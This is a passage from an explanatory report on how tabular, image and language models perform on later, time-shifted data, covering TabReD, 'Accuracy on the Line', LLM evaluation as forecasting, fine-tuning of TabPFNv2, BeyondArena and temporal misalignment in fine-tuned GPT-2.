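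The random-split column helps separate the effect of time from that of using different data. The advantage of numerical embeddings fell from 1.68% on the academic benchmark to 0.61% on TabReD, but it was no larger on random splits of the TabReD tables, so time can't explain the fall. Nearly all of XGBoost's fall, and most of TabR's, came with the change from random to time-ordered splits. Long training with reconstruction went from 1.30% better than the MLP to 0.47% worse when only the data changed, and to 1.98% worse when the split changed too.

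These averages depend heavily on single tables. On the time-ordered splits, TabR's error was about 12% higher than the MLP's on Moscow property prices, 5% lower on temperatures, and within about 1.2% on the other six tables. Long training with reconstruction did far worse than the MLP on loan defaults but differed from it by 2% or less on every other table. TabR's improvement on random splits came mostly from the temperature table. The average therefore doesn't show that retrieval fails on later data, although TabR's poor rank shows that it was rarely among the best.

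Wide tables were also part of the problem. When Rubachev and colleagues kept the time-ordered splits but used only the 20 most important columns, TabR was 1.09% better than the MLP, the best result of any method they tried in that setting. So later test dates alone were not enough to make retrieval fail. But removing columns isn't a good remedy, because it made the MLP 5.65% worse.

They also tried two methods designed to cope with distribution shift, and neither improved on the plain MLP. DeepCORAL trains a network to represent data from different periods similarly, and deep feature reweighting readjusts the trained network on the latest part of the training data.

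TabReD often tests models on data from only slightly later than the training data. The validation and test periods together cover about two weeks around New Year for cooking times, and little more than a week for shop offers. The loan data extend over most of 2020, and the MLP's error on them fell with time. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that the labels became less noisy, and that a model trained on the later loans would have done better still. The benchmark shows that rankings can change over short periods, but not what happens after several years.

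### Accuracy on the line

The strongest evidence that ordinary test scores do predict performance on shifted data comes from images. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest neighbours and random forests to large neural networks. They trained each model on one distribution and tested it both on held-out data from that distribution and on data from a shifted one. Then they plotted one accuracy against the other, with one point per model. On many datasets, the points fell almost exactly on a line:

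Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) ≈ a + b × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy)

Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which maps 50% to 0, 84% to about 1 and 98% to about 2. It stretches the scale near 100%, where a small rise in accuracy removes a large share of the remaining errors. The numbers a and b depend on the pair of datasets, and researchers estimate them from the plotted models.

Suppose a = −0.4 and b = 1. A model with an ordinary accuracy of 80% then has a predicted accuracy of 67.1% on the shifted data, and a model with an ordinary accuracy of 90% has a predicted accuracy of 81.1%. The better model stays better and loses 8.9 points instead of 12.9, even though it has no special ability to handle the shift.

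Effective robustness removes this advantage by comparing a model with the line:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy predicted by the line

With the same line, a model that scores 86% on ordinary data should score 75.2% on the shifted data. If it scores 80% instead, its effective robustness is 4.8 points. But the 90% model, which has an effective robustness of zero, does better on the shifted data, with 81.1%. Effective robustness is useful for finding methods that handle shift unusually well, but a user who wants the most accurate model should look at accuracy on the shifted data.

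The fits were very close. On a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, the line explained 99.6% of the variation between 219 models (R² = 0.996). Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not away from it.

Only one of the datasets, FMoW-WILDS, involved a deliberate shift in time. It contains satellite images, which models classify by land or building use. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the shifted test images from 2016 to 2018. R² was 0.984 across 162 models. Miller and colleagues scored each model by its accuracy in the region where it did worst, so the result mixes the effects of time and region. Their other shifts came from rebuilding a test set, switching to another benchmark, altering images artificially, or moving to new cameras or hospitals.

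Miller and colleagues fine-tuned some ImageNet-pretrained models on the older FMoW satellite images. These models scored higher on both old and new images than models trained from scratch, and they stayed on the same line. This is encouraging for fine-tuned models, but the comparison is with training from scratch, so it doesn't measure the gain from fine-tuning. On the image benchmark CIFAR-10, the researchers could use ImageNet models without fine-tuning because ImageNet includes the same classes. Those models followed a different line, and their scores dropped less on the shifted data.

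They also mention concurrent work in which pretrained models gained accuracy but lost effective robustness during fine-tuning. Both findings are compatible with a better score on shifted data. In the example above, if fine-tuning raised a model's accuracy from 86% to 90% on unshifted data and from 80% to 81.1% on shifted data, the model would lose all of its effective robustness but make fewer errors on both.

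### Why there should be a line, and where it fails

To explain the line, Miller and colleagues use a simplified problem with two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1. The inputs in each class follow a normal distribution in d dimensions, with mean yμ and standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ, scaled to length 1, predicts the sign of θ·x. Its accuracy satisfies

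Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = θ·μ / σ

Now suppose that the distribution shifts, so that μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and σ becomes γσ. Substituting these values gives

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) × θ·Δ

Without its last term, this is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. The last term depends on how closely the classifier's weights line up with the direction of the shift. When the number of dimensions d is large, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, and θ·Δ is typically about 1/√d in size. All classifiers therefore fall close to the line.

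The crucial assumption is that the shift is unrelated to what the models have learned. Gradual change can easily violate this assumption. If a bank slowly changes how it records income, a model that relies heavily on the income column will lose much more accuracy than one that relies on payment history, even if both were equally accurate before. Miller and colleagues also note that pretraining data may contain information about the shift, which could put a pretrained model above the line.

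In their own experiments, the results departed most clearly from the line on Camelyon17-WILDS, where the task is to detect tumours in patches of tissue and the shifted test images come from a new hospital. Models with an ordinary accuracy of 95% scored anywhere from about 50% (chance level) to 95% at the new hospital. The variation remained when they averaged each model over ten training runs, so the random seed doesn't explain it. The results also fit the line poorly when they added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, with an R² of only 0.44. When they gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as the images themselves, R² rose to 0.93, as they expected from their theory. On photographs from new wildlife cameras, the fit was fairly good for pretrained models (R² of 0.88) but poor for models trained from scratch (0.54).

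A high R² can be misleading. If half of a set of models fail on both test sets and half succeed on both, the points form two distant clusters and a line through them will fit well, but that fit is almost no help in identifying the best of the successful models. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) applied this kind of analysis to tables encoded with text embeddings and reports both collapsed models and spurious predictions of performance under shift.

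A similar pattern appears in a related task, detecting inputs unlike the training data. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found that among image classifiers less accurate than a standard one at 76.19%, more accurate models tended to be better detectors, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Among models at or above that accuracy, the correlation was −0.08. The correlation over all the models hid this difference. Detection isn't the same as accuracy on shifted data, so this is only an analogy, but it shows how a relationship that holds among weak models can disappear among strong ones.

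The choice of metric matters too. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) followed one model through training and measured its perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the correct output a higher probability. On familiar data, lower perplexity went with a higher F1 score (correlation −0.94), but on shifted data the correlation was positive, so lower perplexity tended to go with a lower F1 score. A developer who used perplexity to choose among saved versions of that model could easily have picked a bad one.

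### Close competitors can swap places

A correlation close to 1 still allows many reversals between similar models, so TabReD and *Accuracy on the Line* don't necessarily conflict. Suppose the future accuracies of a large set of models have a standard deviation of 10 points, and a line based on ordinary accuracy explains 98.4% of their variance, as on the satellite images. The models' distances from the line then have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points (10 × √0.016). If these distances are independent and normally distributed, the difference between two models' distances has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points.

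When the line predicts that one model will beat another by 5 points, the order reverses in about 0.25% of cases, compared with about 29% when the predicted lead is 1 point. Including a wider range of models in the plot raises R², but doesn't help a developer choose between the best two.

Most of the differences in TabReD are similarly small. Seven of the methods in the table above, including the MLP, have results for both random and time-ordered splits of the same data. The rank correlation between their average improvements on the two kinds of split is 0.57. Without TabR it is 0.89, and the two rankings differ only in that XGBoost and the ensemble of MLP-PLRs swap places at the top, and MLP-PLR and the ensemble of MLPs swap places below them.

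A near-tie is a less likely explanation for TabR's fall from third to last, because its error on property prices was 12% higher. Nearest-neighbour methods also rely on similar training examples, yet on the images that Miller and colleagues studied, they followed the same line as the other models. So retrieval doesn't always fail under shift, but a line fitted to image models may not hold for an industrial table with hundreds of columns. It is sensible to use random-split scores to discard models that are clearly worse, and then to compare the remaining few on a time-ordered split.

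### Evaluation as forecasting

The age of the test data also affects how well a score predicts the next one. In October 2026, Thomas, Block and Goldblum's *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* studied this with 19 open language models and 12 datasets whose examples have dates. The 19 include six models counted twice, with and without a "thinking" mode, so there are 13 distinct models, from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and Llama families. The tasks include answering biomedical questions, classifying patents and rating the severity of software flaws. The study mainly compares existing models as they are, not models before and after fine-tuning.

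They scored each model on each year or month of a dataset, then tried to predict its score in one period from its score in an earlier one. The prediction error grew steadily as the gap between the two periods widened, from one to eight years and from one to 48 months. Large errors grew the most, with the 90th-percentile error rising by 2.5 percentage points over the 48 months.

Next they compared several ways to forecast the next period's score. The simplest was to average all earlier scores, which is roughly what a random sample of a benchmark's questions would give. They also tried using only the latest score, fitting a straight line to the earlier scores, and using Chronos-2, a pretrained time-series forecasting model. The table gives the average size of the error, in percentage points.

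| Forecast | Error for next year | Error for next month |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all earlier scores | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Straight-line trend | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Latest score | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

Using the latest year's score removed about a third of the error, and Chronos-2 did only slightly better. Monthly scores are noisier, so methods that combine several months did better than using the latest month alone. Old scores were sometimes too low as well as too high. Two closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, did worse over the years at predicting which paper a scientific text cites, but better at answering questions about the news.

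Many of the "future" test examples date from before the models' training ended. The news questions, for instance, stop in 2020, years before any of these models came out. For those data, the study measures how scores change as the examples change, not how a model performs on data newer than its training data.

A smaller experiment with LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of dated programming problems, is closer to a true test of forecasting. Forecasting from the latest month's score instead of the average cut the error by 45%. The reduction was 49% when Thomas and colleagues predicted only months after each model's training cut-off, and 39% when the earlier months used for the forecast also had to come after the cut-off.

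### When an old score picks the wrong model

A forecasting error matters most when it leads someone to choose the wrong model. For every possible shortlist drawn from their 19 models, Thomas and colleagues chose the model with the highest forecast and checked whether it was the best in the next period. For yearly data, forecasting with either the latest score or Chronos-2 picked the best model more often than forecasting with the average of all earlier scores. Either method also roughly halved how often the chosen model was more than 2 points less accurate than the best one.

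Choosing a model by its average past score failed worst on a dataset of scientific preprints, where the model has to name a paper's subject from its title. Llama-3.1-70B had the highest average in all 11 test years, although Qwen3-32B with thinking was the best model in 10 of them. Llama had been ahead on the oldest papers, and its scores from those years kept its average higher long after Qwen had overtaken it. The researchers also found that rankings reversed between large and small models of the same family, and between the same model with and without thinking.

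Better forecasts don't always lead to better choices. With monthly data, using the latest score gave smaller errors than the average but picked the best model less often. To explain this, Thomas and colleagues split the error for model m in period t into two parts:

error(m, t) = average error of all 19 models in period t + remainder for model m

If next month's questions are unusually hard, all the models score lower than forecast, which adds to the average error but doesn't change the models' order. Only the remainders, the part of each model's error that isn't shared, can change the order. Using the latest month's score reduced the total error by 19.8%, but the remainders by only 3.3%. Chronos-2 reduced the remainders by 23.3%, and did improve monthly choices. A developer choosing between models should therefore check how well a method predicts the differences between their scores, not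 just the scores themselves.

### Models pretrained one year at a time

To see whether the age of training data matters by itself, Thomas and colleagues pretrained small language models, with 411 million parameters each, on web text from a single year. They did this for each year in three large collections, starting in 2013, and gave every model the same amount of text. If L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on year s, the cost of using the wrong year is

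ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

Subtracting L(t, t) removes the effect of some years being harder to predict than others, as the oracle does in Iovine and colleagues' method. In all three collections, ΔL grew smoothly with the gap between the training and test years. It was also larger when models trained on older text were tested on newer text than in the reverse case. Pendlebury and colleagues found the same asymmetry in malware detectors, which did much better on older apps than on newer ones.

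Some of this change comes from how the text was collected. In 2017, for example, the organisation that collects the web pages widened its coverage, and the number of websites roughly doubled in one collection and tripled in another. Whether the world or the data collection has changed makes little difference to a model in use, since both alter its inputs. But the size of the effect on web text may not carry over to hospital or bank data.

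A related experiment tested whether recent scores can be used to choose between two similar models. At each cut-off date, one model was pretrained on all earlier web text and the other on only the last five years of it. Both were then tested on the following year's web text, medical abstracts and preprints. The model that scored better on the latest year's test data was also better on the following year's in 97% of cases. On web text, choosing by scores on five-year-old test data gave the better model only 51% of the time, no better than chance. On medical abstracts and preprints, older test data worked about as well as recent data.

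## What happens when a tabular foundation model is fine-tuned and tested on later data?

TabReD's main comparison covers only models trained from scratch, so it doesn't show how well a fine-tuned foundation model performs on later data. In June 2025, Rubachev and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning TabPFNv2 on 21 academic tables with random splits and on small subsamples of the eight TabReD tables with time-ordered splits. Fine-tuning improved results on almost all tables of both kinds, but earlier methods still performed better on the TabReD tables. Change over time is one possible reason, but the study doesn't rule out several others.

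### Fine-tuning a model that reads its training table

To fine-tune a model that normally learns in context, one has to train it on the kind of task it will perform. With a table of 10,000 rows, a training step might give the model 9,000 rows with their labels and ask it to predict the labels of the other 1,000. If C is the set of labelled rows and Q the set of rows to predict, the step changes the weights θ a little to reduce

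L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y | x, C), summed over the rows (x, y) in Q

After fine-tuning, the model still needs the labelled table whenever it makes a prediction, but Rubachev and colleagues found that it gives more weight than it did before to training rows whose labels are close to the correct answer.

The study compared full fine-tuning with LoRA, with updating only the last layers, and with updating only the embeddings, normalisation layers and prediction head. The table gives average scores on six of the academic tables for these methods and three rivals: tuned XGBoost, the retrieval-based ModernNCA, and TabM, a neural network that averages many predictions made with mostly shared weights. Scores are root-mean-square error (RMSE), where lower is better, for the two house-price tables and accuracy for the other four.

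| Method | California houses (RMSE) | Miami houses (RMSE) | Adult (accuracy) | Churn (accuracy) | MagicTelescope (accuracy) | Upselling (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.4319 | 0.1439 | 0.8719 | 0.8610 | 0.8539 | 0.7922 |
| ModernNCA | 0.4236 | 0.1501 | 0.8676 | 0.8584 | 0.8580 | 0.7929 |
| TabM | 0.4323 | 0.1412 | 0.8675 | 0.8606 | 0.8637 | 0.8042 |
| TabPFNv2, in-context | 0.3987 | 0.1369 | 0.8588 | 0.8590 | 0.8647 | 0.8109 |
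| Last layers only | 0.3897 | 0.1329 | 0.8702 | 0.8628 | 0.8765 | 0.8022 |
| Embeddings, normalisation and head | 0.3880 | 0.1339 | 0.8705 | 0.8605 | 0.8765 | 0.8054 |
| LoRA | 0.3836 | 0.1333 | 0.8704 | 0.8609 | 0.8738 | 0.8077 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3822 | 0.1334 | 0.8710 | 0.8647 | 0.8765 | 0.7983 |
| Ensemble of fully fine-tuned models | 0.3789 | 0.1316 | 0.8723 | 0.8665 | 0.8803 | 0.8056 |

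Whether the model is fine-tuned matters more than which method is used. On Adult, where the task is predicting whether a person has a high income, the four methods are within 0.1 percentage points of each other. On the California table, LoRA gets about 90% of the gain from full fine-tuning, and updating the last layers gets a little over half. Rubachev and colleagues recommend full fine-tuning because it did about as well as anything else and took less time than LoRA. Adding a more elaborate embedding for numerical columns before full fine-tuning helped slightly on Adult (0.8723) and hurt slightly on the California table (0.3843).

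### Scores on the academic tables

On the California table, where TabPFNv2 was already ahead of its rivals, full fine-tuning reduced its RMSE by about 4%, from 0.399 to 0.382. On Adult, it started behind all three rivals. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 85.9% to 87.1%, which removed about 9% of its errors and put it ahead of TabM and ModernNCA and almost level with XGBoost.

Across all the academic tables, TabPFNv2 without fine-tuning was about as good as MLP-PLR, the network with numerical embeddings that did well in TabReD, and generally worse than the strongest recent networks. The fine-tuned TabPFNv2 was the best single model, and averaging five fine-tuning runs gave another substantial improvement.

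The exceptions included the upselling table, which records whether a telephone customer bought an upgrade. Accuracy on it fell from 81.1% to 79.8% after full fine-tuning, and all the partial methods also made it worse. Scores on this table varied by about 0.9 points between runs, so the drop could partly be noise. On a table of Brazilian house prices, the error rose from 0.046 to 0.057, but it varied by 0.024 between runs, far too much to draw a conclusion.

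Two features of the design limit the comparison with other methods. Rubachev and colleagues used only tables that fit on a single 80 GB GPU, and the largest training set has 34,521 rows. They also used the data preparation that each method's developers recommend, so some of the differences may come from the preparation rather than the models.

### The test on TabReD

The full TabReD tables were too large for fine-tuning, so Rubachev and colleagues drew five subsamples from each. Every subsample's training set has just under a million table cells, so the widest tables have the fewest training rows.

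| TabReD table | Columns | Training rows | Rows per column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel times | 986 | 1,014 | 1.0 |
| Loan defaults | 696 | 1,436 | 2.1 |
| Moscow property prices | 392 | 2,551 | 6.5 |
| Insurance sales | 299 | 3,344 | 11 |
| Grocery delivery times | 223 | 4,484 | 20 |
| Cooking times | 192 | 5,208 | 27 |
| Shop offers | 119 | 8,403 | 71 |
| Temperatures | 103 | 9,708 | 94 |

The median academic table in the study has 11 columns and 9,752 training rows. The upselling table has the fewest rows per column of the academic tables, at 73. Seven of the eight TabReD subsamples have fewer than 73 rows per column.

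In the study, the fine-tuned model no longer ranked first on later data, but fine-tuning still improved on in-context learning on almost all of the TabReD tables. The exception was Sberbank Housing, a table of Moscow property prices, where fine-tuning often made the predictions worse.

Rubachev and colleagues call TabPFNv2 *without* fine-tuning "less stable" than TabM on the TabReD subsamples, and TabPFNv2's results in general less stable on TabReD than on the academic tables. By "less stable" they mean more uneven across tables and subsamples. Neither comparison shows that fine-tuning made TabPFNv2 less stable.

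Some of the unevenness is not directly related to time. The five subsamples of a table share a source and undergo much the same shift, so if a method does well on one and badly on another, the choice of rows must matter. This is unsurprising with about a thousand rows and a thousand columns. Shift could still amplify such differences, just as scores in TabReD varied more between seeds on time-ordered test sets than on random ones.

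### Is time the cause?

Rubachev and colleagues say only that the uneven results "may be related" to temporal shift, which could be a problem for models that predict from similar training rows. TabReD gives this idea some support, because the retrieval-based TabR lost most of its advantage on the benchmark's time-ordered splits. TabR's worst result by far was on Moscow property prices, the one table on which fine-tuning often hurt TabPFNv2. A model that copies the prices of similar flats will be inaccurate if market prices have changed since those sales.

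But the academic and TabReD tables also differ in ways unrelated to time. Engineers built many of the TabReD columns for a particular purpose, and the subsamples have few rows for each column. TabR itself beat the plain network on time-ordered data once the tables had only their 20 most important columns. Fine-tuning also reduced accuracy on the upselling table, which has the most columns of the 21 academic tables and was not split by time. One noisy table is weak evidence, but it suggests that fine-tuning can fail for reasons other than change over time.

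Two of the TabReD subsamples, the loan and travel-time tables, were also wider than TabPFNv2's developers would recommend, with 696 and 986 columns. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) gives 10,000 rows and 500 columns as the largest size at which TabPFNv2 achieved state-of-the-art results. Exceeding that size isn't always harmful, since fine-tuning worked well on at least two of the four academic tables with more than 10,000 training rows (California and Adult). But unlike extra rows, which give a model more information about the same columns, extra columns give it more chances to find patterns that aren't real.

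The width problem could also interact with time. A table with a thousand columns has more columns whose meaning might change between training and testing, and a small training set makes it harder to learn which ones to ignore. In that case, the poor results would come from width and time together, and each might do little damage without the other.

### The missing comparison

To find out whether time reduces the benefit of fine-tuning, one would have to test the same pretrained model with and without fine-tuning, on random and time-ordered splits of the same tables. Write S(m, s) for the score of version m on split s, where higher is better. The fine-tuning gain on split s is

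G(s) = S(fine-tuned, s) − S(in-context, s)

and the amount by which it shrinks is G(random) − G(time-ordered). Here is an invented example with accuracies.

| Version | Random split | Time-ordered split | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | 80% | 76% | 4 points |
| Fine-tuned | 84% | 77% | 7 points |
| Fine-tuning gain | 4 points | 1 point | 3 points |

Reading down the last column or along the last row gives the same answer. The gain from fine-tuning shrinks by 3 points because the fine-tuned model loses 3 points more than the in-context model. In this example, the fine-tuned model is still the better choice on later data.

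Rubachev and colleagues reported results on random splits of the academic tables and time-ordered splits of TabReD. They didn't test random splits of the TabReD subsamples, so we don't know how large the gain would have been there. It might have been just as small as on the time-ordered splits, as was the case for the advantage of numerical embeddings in the TabReD benchmark.

The experiment would not need much compute. Eight tables, two kinds of split, three cut-off dates and five seeds make 240 fine-tuning runs, and the in-context predictions need much less compute. Full fine-tuning on the California table took 155 seconds, and the TabReD subsamples have about ten times as many cells. If the time grows in proportion to the number of cells, all the runs would take roughly four days on one GPU, not counting the search for good training settings.

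The random and time-ordered training sets would have to be the same size, and the data used to decide when to stop fine-tuning should come from the same kind of split as the test data. If fine-tuning helped less on the time-ordered split, drift would not be the only possible explanation. The model might have learned to recognise near-duplicates of its training rows, which would inflate the gain on the random split. The gain would then shrink on a time-ordered split even if the underlying relationship had never changed. The result would still be useful to anyone deciding whether to trust a random-split gain.

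### BeyondArena's evidence on time and size

The best evidence against blaming time alone comes from BeyondArena, the benchmark in *Beyond IID* (June 2026). It compares 11 models on 142 tables. Three are foundation models (TabPFN-2.6, TabICLv2 and TabDPT). The other eight are a linear model, five decision-tree methods, and the neural networks RealMLP and TabM. All but the linear model are methods a company would seriously consider today.

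The foundation models used only in-context learning, without fine-tuning or tuning of their settings. The benchmark tried up to 25 settings for each conventional model and combined the best ones into an ensemble. For the time-ordered tables, where models were tested on later data, it chose those settings by cross-validation on blocks of consecutive dates rather than a random split.

Over the whole benchmark, the foundation models did best on small tables and on tables with random splits. They trailed the tuned conventional models on time-ordered tables, which seems to agree with the TabPFNv2 result. But 57% of the time-ordered tables also have more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the rest.

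Size alone could produce a gap between the two groups. Suppose the best foundation model ranks four places lower on large tables than on smaller ones, and time makes no difference. Its average rank would then drop by 2.3 places on the time-ordered tables (0.57 × 4) and by 0.3 places on the others (0.08 × 4). Someone who compared only those averages might attribute the two-place gap to time.

Part of the gap on large tables was also artificial. TabPFN-2.6 and TabDPT didn't run on tables with more than 100,000 training rows, so the benchmark used the score of a random forest with default settings instead. Their low ratings on those tables therefore don't measure how they handle time. When the researchers kept only the 120 tables with up to 100,000 training rows, which needed no substitute scores, the foundation models caught up with the conventional ones in several of the categories where they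 had trailed. But TabICLv2 and TabPFN-3, which did run on the larger tables, were far behind there, so the substitute scores don't explain the whole gap.

To separate the possible causes, the researchers fitted a linear regression with one observation per table. In simplified form,

rank = a + b₁ × time-ordered + b₂ × grouped + b₃ × large + b₄ × wide + … + error

where "rank" is the position of the best foundation model on that table, including TabPFN-3, and each of the other terms is 1 if the table has that property and 0 if it doesn't. "Grouped" refers to grouped splits, and the omitted terms describe the types of column. The coefficient b₁ estimates how many places the best foundation model loses on time-ordered tables compared with tables that are otherwise similar. Only grouped splits and having more than 100,000 rows had statistically significant effects. Time order did not, and neither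 did having more than 100 columns.

### What the regression leaves open

This result makes it hard to argue that foundation models are generally bad at predicting later data. It doesn't show that time has no effect, and there are several reasons to be careful with it.

Only a few tables are available to estimate the effect. *Beyond IID* reports that 22 of the 142 tables are large. Combined with the percentages above, this means that either 21 or 23 tables are time-ordered. The two possible breakdowns are shown below.

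| | Up to 100,000 training rows | More than 100,000 training rows |
|---|---|---|
| Time-ordered | 9 or 10 | 12 or 13 |
| Other | 110 or 111 | 9 or 10 |

The regression relies mostly on the 9 or 10 smaller time-ordered tables and the 9 or 10 large tables with other splits to separate the effect of time from that of size. With so few tables, it could easily miss an effect of one or two places in the ranking. A confidence interval for b₁ would be more informative than saying that it isn't significant, because it would show how large an effect the data can rule out.

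More than half of the large tables are time-ordered, so some of the performance loss attributed to size might come from time. The regression adds up the effects of the properties separately, so it would miss this if time mattered mainly on large tables, for instance because they tend to cover longer periods. Prior Labs claims that TabPFN-3 beats gradient-boosted trees tuned for eight hours on tables of up to a million rows and 200 columns, but BeyondArena found it far behind on large tables. The two evaluations use different tables and competing models, so they don't directly contradict each other. But if TabPFN-3 can handle a million rows in some tables, the number of rows is probably not the only reason it does poorly on others.

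Ranks can also hide decay. If every model loses ten points on later data, their order doesn't change, and b₁ will be zero. So the regression tests whether foundation models decline more than other models. That is the right comparison for choosing a model, but it can't be used to estimate how accurate the model will be next year.

BeyondArena's main limitation for explaining the TabPFNv2 result is that it didn't test fine-tuning, as its researchers acknowledge. It therefore doesn't show whether a model that holds up well with its original weights still does so after fine-tuning on one period's data. Large tables can't explain what Rubachev and colleagues saw either, because none of their TabReD subsamples had more than 10,000 training rows. BeyondArena's results on time-ordered tables below 100,000 rows are more relevant. Foundation models were competitive on these tables without fine-tuning,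 while TabPFNv2, also without fine-tuning, gave uneven results on much smaller time-ordered tables. The newer models may simply be better, or the TabReD subsamples may have been difficult mainly because they had few rows per column.

Both studies have authors with a stake in the models. Four of *Beyond IID*'s ten authors are affiliated with Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, and two others helped develop TabICLv2. One of those two is also an author of RealMLP, a leading rival. An explanation based on size suits developers of foundation models, who can present size as an engineering problem that the next version will solve. Two of the TabPFNv2 study's authors, Kotelnikov and Babenko, also helped develop TabM, which came out ahead on TabReD. These ties don't make either result wrong. BeyondArena reports clear failures of its authors' own models and makes its code and data public, and the TabPFNv2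 study found that fine-tuning made a competitor's model the best on academic data. But it would be good for a group that hasn't developed any of the models to run the four-way comparison.

### Newer models

Prior Labs tested its newest model, TabPFN-3.5, on a reduced version of BeyondArena in September 2026. TabPFN-3.5 had the highest overall rating, but ensembles of tuned neural networks did better on the time-ordered tables. When Prior Labs left out tables with more than 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 did at least as well as the best conventional models on time-ordered data. The company warns that the time-ordered tables also tend to be large, and that some of its ratings are too uncertain to rank the models exactly. These results agree with the regression in *Beyond IID* but don't independently confirm it, because they come from the same tables and several of the same people worked on both.

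TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million parameters, up from just over 50 million in its predecessor. Prior Labs also changed its synthetic training data to include more tables with many columns, categories that take many values, and test rows from new groups. It lists no change aimed at temporal shift, so if the improvement on time-ordered tables is real, it probably comes from the model being better in general. As with the image models in *Accuracy on the Line*, a better model can do better on shifted data without any special ability to handle shift.

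These results are again for in-context learning. Developers have mostly tested fine-tuned versions of recent models on standard benchmarks with random splits. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reports that further training on real tables, after pretraining on synthetic ones, increased the model's lead on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 tables. *TabICLv2* reports that on TALENT, another large benchmark, the further-trained TabPFN-2.5 has an average rank of 5.11, compared with 5.45 without the extra training. The extra training used a general collection of tables, not the target task's past data. It therefore probably carries less risk of learning one period's peculiarities than training on a single company's records from last year.

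*Localized TabICLv2* (2026), which gives the model only the training rows nearest to each test row, also reports results on TabArena. Fine-tuning improved the model on most tables, such as one for predicting which customers would leave a bank, but made it worse on a table of molecular data. Similarly, fine-tuning usually helped TabPFNv2 on academic data, but not always.

Foundation models respond differently to fine-tuning, even on random splits. *Exploring Fine-Tuning for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) measured their expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On TALENT, one form of fine-tuning raised this error for four of the six models. It rose from 0.022 to 0.036 for TabICL and from 0.031 to 0.056 for TabDPT, hardly changed for TabPFN, and fell from 0.224 to 0.033 for Mitra, which had been very badly calibrated. Calibration would matter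 as much as accuracy to a lender that uses predicted probabilities to set interest rates. Given these differences between models, a finding about TabPFNv2, on random or time-ordered data, may not hold for fine-tuned foundation models in general.

*V4FinBench* (2026) fine-tuned TabPFN to predict corporate bankruptcies at several horizons. The best version's F1 score ranged from 0.41 at the easiest horizon to 0.06 at the hardest. This difference does not measure decay, because predicting that a firm will fail several years from now is harder than predicting that it will fail soon, even for a newly trained model. Measuring decay would require keeping the horizon fixed and testing the model on firms from later and later years.

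The most encouraging result for fine-tuned models tested on later data comes from *iLTM* (2025). Its pretrained hypernetwork generates the weights of another network, which users can then fine-tune on their own table. In its developers' own tests on TabReD's time-ordered splits, iLTM had the best average rank over the eight tasks, ahead of gradient-boosted trees, recent neural networks and a retrieval-based model. These tests also used far more data than the TabPFNv2 study, with up to 423,000 rows in a table.

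iLTM differs from TabPFNv2 in its architecture, its pretraining and the amount of data it used, so its success doesn't identify what went wrong in the earlier study. An average rank over eight tables can also hide a bad failure on one of them, as the TabReD results for property prices showed. And a high rank on time-ordered splits doesn't reveal how much of iLTM's performance comes from fine-tuning, or whether that contribution would have been larger on shuffled versions of the same tables.

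## Do models for text, images and health records show the same pattern?

Models for text, images and health records show the same pattern only in part. They often do worse on later data, but the loss ranges from almost nothing to more than 40 points, and some fine-tuned models do better. The studies cover years or decades, much longer than most of TabReD's test periods. Almost all of them measure how scores change over time but not the gain from fine-tuning, so they can't show whether that gain shrinks.

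### Language models fine-tuned on old labels

Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, on eight tasks. They divided each task's data into periods, fine-tuned a separate model on each, and tested the models on data from the same period and from other periods. The training sets for a task were about equal in size, and each score is an average over five seeds. The drop in performance from training on the wrong period is the score of a model fine-tuned on the test period minus the score of one fine-tuned on another period. Like Iovine and colleagues' oracle, this comparison accounts for some periods being harder than others.

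Luu and colleagues fitted a line to estimate how fast this loss grows as the two periods move apart. The rate differed widely between tasks, even between two that both used tweets. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, fell by 7.7 points a year for predicting an American politician's party from a tweet, but by only about 1 point a year for classifying names in tweets as people, places or organisations. It fell by 5.5 points a year for identifying which of three outlets had published a news article, and by 0.3 for predicting the star rating of a Yelp review.

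The party task had the largest losses:

| Fine-tuned on tweets from | Tested on 2015 | Tested on 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 91.4 | 48.4 |
| 2020 | 45.8 | 78.0 |

The 2015 model lost 43.0 points over five years and ended up no better than a coin toss. About 13 of those points reflect harder tweets, since even a model fine-tuned on tweets from 2020 scored only 78.0 on that year's tweets. The other 30 or so reflect the age of the labels. On a task about scientific terms, the newer abstracts were easier. A model fine-tuned on abstracts from before 2000 fell from 67.9 to 57.2 on abstracts from 2010 to 2016, a loss of 10.7 points. A model fine-tuned on the newer abstracts scored 72.5 on them, 15.3 points more than the older model.

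Some of the loss on the party task came from a change in label frequencies, but this can't explain a fall to chance level. Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by more than two to one in 2015, and by 2020 the ratio had reversed. If the model gives each tweet a score, and each party's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, then reversing a two-to-one ratio would raise the error rate of a classifier about as accurate as the 2015 model only from about 8% to about 11%. The relation between words and parties must have changed too. This may be because the president was a Democrat in 2015 and a Republican in 2020, so criticism of the president shifted from mostly Republican tweets to mostly Democratic ones.

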